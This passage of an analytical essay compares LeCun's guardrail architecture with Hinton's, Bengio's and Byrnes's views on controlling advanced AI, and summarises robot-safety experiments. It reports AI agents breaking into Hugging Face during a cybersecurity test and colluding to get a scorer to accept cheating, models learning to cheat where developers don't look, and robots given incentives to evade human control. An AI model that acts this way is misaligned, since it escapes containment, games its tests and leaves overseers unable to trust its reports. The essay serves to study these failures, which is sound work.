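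The same reasoning makes Yudkowsky's view difficult to test. If good behaviour in weak systems counts for little, today's systems can hardly refute him. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer because they work at Mechanize, a company whose critics say it will help destroy the world, but the complaint is fair. It also applies to LeCun, because nobody can yet check his claim about a machine that doesn't exist.

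Concern about a mistake that people can't undo has spread beyond Yudkowsky's circle. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind at about the same time as Bengio. LeCun, an old friend who worked with him in Toronto in the 1980s, told Griffiths that Hinton had gone through "some sort of epiphany" in the spring of 2023. Hinton had expected human-level AI in 50 to 100 years and now thought it might take 20. Part of his reason is that digital machines can share what they learn more fully than people can. People pass on knowledge through books and lectures, and their audience picks up only some of it. Identical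 copies of a neural network can each learn from different data and then combine the changes directly, so every copy gains what the others have learned.

In August 2025 Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that people could not keep machines much smarter than themselves subservient, because the machines would find ways around any control. He said the only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was a mother controlled by her baby. He proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even when it no longer had to obey them. He admitted he did not know how to do this technically.

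LeCun saw Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own idea, and the two agree on a good deal. Neither thinks that intelligence makes a machine benevolent, and both want to build in concern for people from the start, using animal instincts as a model. Hinton's proposal is close to the empathy guardrail on LeCun's list.

They disagree about LeCun's other main guardrail, submission. LeCun imagines people as bosses with a staff of brilliant assistants. Hinton thinks the assistants will outgrow the boss, and that what they want will then matter more than what anyone tells them to do. LeCun can answer that a machine with a built-in drive to submit would not try to escape control, because it would want to obey. But that drive would then serve the same purpose as Hinton's maternal instinct, and engineers would face the same unsolved problem of specifying it correctly.

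Hinton's version has a drawback that LeCun's does not. A good mother responds to her baby's cries, but she also decides when the baby goes to bed and keeps it away from the stairs, even when it objects. People in the care of such machines might survive and be comfortable without deciding anything important about their future. That could still be an existential catastrophe under the usual definition.

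Hinton's concern has not eased since then. On 10 September 2026 the BBC asked him whether the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years was above 10%. He said 10% was not unreasonable, according to Dong (董, 2026) in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Hinton added that the risk is very hard to estimate because humans have never made anything that might be smarter than they are. His figure is a judgement, since there are no records of similar cases from which to calculate a better one.

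### Bengio's AI without goals

Bengio thinks a lower probability than Hinton's is enough to justify action. He told the podcast host Wiblin that even a 1% chance of "something going really, really bad" was unacceptable to him. In 2019 he had noticed that Russell and LeCun differed on this point, and he now sides with Russell.

He has also become more doubtful about correcting faults as they appear. In a blog post of 11 September 2026, which Dong summarised, Bengio wrote that AI systems can already plan over days or weeks and have the hacking and persuasion skills to do serious harm. He warned that companies' attempts to fix misaligned behaviour may only hide it, by rewarding and selecting systems that cheat without getting caught. If a developer retrains a model each time it cheats on a test, the model may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat where the developer doesn't look. The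 test result would be clean either way. LeCun's plan to add new terms to the objective depends on people noticing what went wrong, so hidden faults would be a serious problem for it.

Bengio's evidence comes from LLM-based systems, which LeCun also considers unsafe. In May 2026 LeCun explained his differences with Hinton and Bengio on a podcast and predicted that the industry would recognise the shift away from LLMs by early 2027, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, blamed the summer's rogue-agent incidents on weak containment rather than any inner drive towards autonomy, much as LeCun did when he spoke to Forlini. Weak containment explains how the agents got out but leaves open why they tried to.

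Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025, and he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. It would be a predictor that has no goals and does not choose actions. One part would form theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research, or to check the plans of other AI systems by asking how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. If the probability was above a set limit, the action would not go ahead.

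The predictor is supposed to consider many theories at once and weight each by how probable it is. Imagine that a chemical plant's AI wants to open a valve. A theory with a 90% probability implies a 0.1% chance of an accident, and a rival theory with a 10% probability implies a 30% chance. A system that trusted only its best theory would report 0.1% and open the valve. Averaging over both gives

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309

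or about 3%. With a limit of 1%, the predictor would block the action. This is how Bengio hopes to guard against a machine that is confident and wrong.

Bengio's proposal has much in common with LeCun's, despite their public quarrel. Both depend on a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions, and both use its predictions to reject dangerous plans. LeCun connects the model to a planner and a task objective. He thinks the objective gives people control, because the planner can pursue only what they specify. Bengio thinks the objective creates the danger, because a machine with a goal has a reason to stop people from interfering, so he would keep the most capable part of the system free of goals.

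It may be hard to keep Scientist AI from being turned into an agent. Customers want machines that do things, and anyone with a good enough predictor could build an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out the answer. When Scientist AI serves as a check on another system, that system still has goals and may look for plans whose dangers the predictor underestimates. The people who set the limit also have to define what counts as harm, as LeCun's engineers would for their guardrails.

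## Whether built-in guardrails would keep such a system under control

LeCun proposes fixing an agent's basic objectives in advance. This would stop them from drifting, but it would not ensure that they are the right objectives or that the machine measures them correctly.

Steven Byrnes works full-time on how to give brain-like AI safe motivations. He shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how powerful AI will work, and he thinks the 2022 architecture might lead to controllable machines. But in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023), he objects that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost, the fixed module that scores how bad a state is for the agent.

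### Byrnes's critique

Byrnes starts with hunger, pain and curiosity, three drives that LeCun's paper suggests for the module. Suppose a robot's hunger cost rises as its battery runs down. If the robot predicts that people might not recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by sweet-talking them or, better still, by going somewhere it can plug itself in without permission. Similarly, a robot that avoids pain has a reason to stop people from hurting it, and a curious one has a reason to get away from people who give it dull work. All three drives make control over people useful to the robot, even though none of them is a wish to dominate.

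Byrnes thinks that removing the three drives would not be enough. A machine may need curiosity to learn, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentive. He also doubts that treating the machines well would make them kind, because kindness has to be a drive of its own. Sociopaths feel hunger and curiosity too, but they may cooperate only as long as it benefits them.

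LeCun's paper proposes social drives, such as empathy and a liking for human company and praise, but describes them in only a few phrases. Byrnes had to guess how engineers would turn these into code. In his version, they film the robot's surroundings and pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are joyful, whether the robot is in their company, whether someone is praising it and whether someone is in pain. The engineers combine the ratings, counting pain as a negative, and train a neural network to predict the result. Then they freeze the network and put it inside the intrinsic cost.

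In one scenario, people are strapped to beds on morphine drips, so delirious that they keep thanking the machine. The raters never saw anything like this, so the network has to extrapolate from ordinary scenes. It could give the scene top marks for company, joy and praise, and a zero for pain. Nothing in the score counts against this outcome, though Byrnes does not say that a robot would necessarily bring it about.

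Any classifier can extrapolate badly, but the danger is greater here because the planner searches for whatever scores well. Byrnes imagines a robot that scores well by watching films of happy people. It starts making its own films and, while adjusting the settings, finds an odd visual texture that scores far higher than any real happy person. Because the intrinsic cost is immutable, the robot cannot correct the mistake through experience. Engineers would have to notice it and replace the module.

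The trainable critic, which estimates future intrinsic cost, adds another source of error. It learns from states the robot has already been in, so it has little basis for judging a plan that uses technology nobody has tried. If it underestimates the cost of a strange plan, the planner will favour that plan because of the error. Engineers could penalise unfamiliar plans, but Byrnes thinks the obvious ways to do this would cripple the machine's ability to learn and do research.

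One reader objected that the intrinsic cost would take the world model's latent state as input, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might reduce the intrinsic cost's errors but thought it would make labelling harder. People would find it harder to rate a list of numbers whose meaning they don't know than to rate a picture. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of those numbers could change while the intrinsic cost stays the same.

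### A guardrail that works as designed and still fails

The warehouse robot shows how such an error could defeat a guardrail. At a guardrail weight of 1, it chose plan B, the detour around the workers. Suppose it now finds plan C, a shortcut behind some shelves where someone is kneeling out of view.

| | Task cost | Predicted guardrail cost | True guardrail cost | Predicted total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
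| Plan B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Plan C | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The robot takes plan C because 3 is less than 4, and it hits the person. It had checked the plan against the guardrail and the plan passed, so it did not ignore the guardrail or trade safety for speed. A higher weight would not have helped, because the predicted penalty was zero and any weight multiplied by zero is zero. A hard constraint would also have allowed the plan.

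A more thorough search makes this kind of failure more likely. Imagine that the guardrail wrongly clears a dangerous route only once in 1,000 times. If the robot considers one such route, the chance of a mistake is 0.1%. If it considers 1,000 of them, all quicker than plan B, and the errors are independent, the chance that the guardrail clears at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. The robot would then prefer that route to the safe one. As the planner improves, the guardrail has to improve with it.

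### Replies to the critique

Roman Leventov, who had commented on a draft of Byrnes's post, argued that a modified version of LeCun's design might be alignable. He proposed an "Altruism Controller", a module that records how much each plan is motivated by concern for people and how much by drives such as saving power or gaining resources. If self-interested drives dominated a plan more than usual for that kind of situation, the module would make the system reconsider. Leventov also wanted the world model to learn slowly, so that the people and modules overseeing it could keep up. He admitted that the controller could fail, that a robot might tamper with it and that the scheme would need much new science. Byrnes replied that he had no idea what code to write for some of it. The controller would also have trouble with plan C, because it would use the same mistaken costs as the planner and detect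 nothing unusual.

The architecture may make plans easier to inspect. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post about the 2022 paper, points out that such a planner predicts the states it expects to bring about, so a person or program could look for catastrophic ones before the machine acts. Many other systems have no explicit plan to examine. The check depends on being able to read the latent states, which one commenter thought would be extraordinarily hard, though harder still in other designs. It also depends on keeping the modules separate during training. If engineers trained them together, the world model might influence the choice of actions in ways that the plan doesn't show.

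LeCun does not appear to have answered Byrnes directly. In 2023 he admitted to Griffiths that his solution was untested, but he ended the same answer with "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." An untested solution is weak support for that confidence. Byrnes expected people to defend the 2022 paper as an early sketch in which every part is unfinished. He thinks safety is different because if researchers solve the other parts first, they will know how to build powerful machines but not safe ones. He urged LeCun to say publicly whether the safety problem is worth working on.

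LeCun's general answer is to use many simple rules and to test gradually. Adding rules greatly reduces the risk if they fail independently. If the robot has two guardrails that each miss one dangerous route in 1,000, both will miss the same route only once in a million. Over 1,000 such routes, the chance of at least one failure falls from 63% with one guardrail to about 0.1% with two. But rules that rely on the same latent state do not fail independently. If that state leaves out the kneeling worker, the rule against running people over, the rule about swinging an arm and the empathy cost will all fail. A separate sensor that cuts power to the wheels would add more protection than ten more rules in the planner.

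### Experiments with robots

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests what happens when a latent state lacks the information a guardrail needs. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. One safety system used a world model trained on ordinary camera images, which reveal little about temperature. Another also had an infrared camera. In 20 trials each, the system with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the system without it failed to lift the pan 85% of the time.

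In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with full bottles, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the movements that caused one. A model that also had a touch sensor made that mistake once. In these errors, as in plan C, the predicted cost was low and the true cost was high.

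Both problems had partial remedies. The researchers trained a model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, and the robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the ordinary camera, though often earlier than necessary. For the rice, they made the robot stop at a much lower predicted risk. The camera-only robot and the robot with touch then each spilled rice in 14% of trials with full bottles, close to the 12% target. But when the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the camera-only robot did not pour 82% of the time, compared with 40% for the robot with touch.

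LeCun's own recent work on planning does not fill this gap. He is a co-author of LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that learns from video and actions and can train on a single graphics chip in a few hours. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, list him under New York University and do not name AMI Labs as an affiliation. They tested the model on four simulated tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block and moving a cube with a robot arm. The planner minimises

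‖s(T) − s(goal)‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted final state and the state in a picture of the goal. There is no guardrail cost in this formula, and the main tests measured success at the task and knowledge of physics, not safety. The model's predictions also lost some fine details, such as the exact angle of the robot's gripper. A rule about where a knife is pointing would depend on details of that kind.

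Other researchers have added safety limits to models of this type. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise forbidden latent states and then allowed for mistakes in both the classifier and the world model. Their method, conformal prediction, measures prediction errors on recorded examples kept out of training and sets a margin large enough to cover, say, 95% of those errors. The planner accepts a plan only if it would stay safe even with an error of that size. With a margin of 0.7 metres, the warehouse robot would reject a route that it predicted would pass 0.5 metres from a worker.

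The margins made a large difference on two simulated tasks. When an arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm, the full method stayed within the limit in 94% of runs. Planners with the same learned limit but no margin for error did so in 25% to 31% of runs, and two earlier safety methods failed every time. When two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle, the full method avoided the obstacle in every run, compared with 69% to 78% of runs without the margin. On a simpler task that limited the angle of a joint, the method always stayed within the limit, with or without the margin. The researchers also moved a rope with real robot arms, but without the safety limits.

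*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a guardrail like LeCun's. It used LeWorldModel to park simulated vehicles. They had to avoid obstacles, stay within the permitted area and, in the case of a tractor with a trailer, avoid jackknifing. One version learned to predict the distance to the nearest obstacle and added a large penalty to any plan predicted to end in a collision. The paper's own method, also called JEPA-Shield, instead converts LeWorldModel's predictions into physical positions, adds calibrated safety margins and keeps a braking plan ready in case no other plan passes its checks. Each method ran 96 times in each setting.

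| Setting | Penalty only: parked | Penalty only: unsafe | JEPA-Shield: parked | JEPA-Shield: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 29.2% | 36.5% | 84.4% | 0% |
| Tractor-trailer | 35.4% | 41.7% | 82.3% | 0% |
| Car in a photorealistic car park | 57.3% | 12.5% | 99.0% | 0% |

The penalty failed often even though the danger was easy to define. JEPA-Shield also predicts motion differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using constraints instead of penalties. But when the researchers kept the shield and removed only the calibrated margins, unsafe runs returned in two of the three settings. The full system had no failures in 288 runs, which is an impressive record for parking, but its true failure rate could still be about 1%.

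The mathematical guarantee covers only errors in predicting the vehicle's motion, not mistakes about where the obstacles are, and it assumes that the obstacles stay still. It also applies only to plans that resemble the calibration examples. The planner examines many plans and keeps the best, and the researchers acknowledge that they have to assume the chosen plan is still typical. Byrnes argues that a powerful search would tend to choose atypical plans.

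These experiments support LeCun's approach for narrow machines. Engineers can make a planner with a learned world model much safer if they can measure the danger and allow for the model's errors. All three teams had a correct answer to calibrate against, such as a temperature reading or a simulator's record of a collision. Nobody has an equivalent for submission or empathy, and none of the experiments tested whether a guardrail for either could be calibrated. For submission, engineers would need examples in which they already knew whether a machine was truly deferring to people or only appearing to, and those examples would have to remain typical as the machine became more capable.

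### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their cybersecurity skills. LeCun, who blames leaky sandboxes, told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, concluded that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Greenblatt added that they had worked together to get the scorer to accept cheating. Nobody had asked them to attack another company, so LeCun's description is accurate only if their task was to get a high score by any means. If it was, the incident supports his critics, who warn that a machine can do harm by pursuing the objective it was given. LeCun is right that better containment could have prevented the break-in,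 and these were LLM agents, not planners with his guardrails. But a planner whose guardrails did not cover other companies' computers could have had the same reason to break in.
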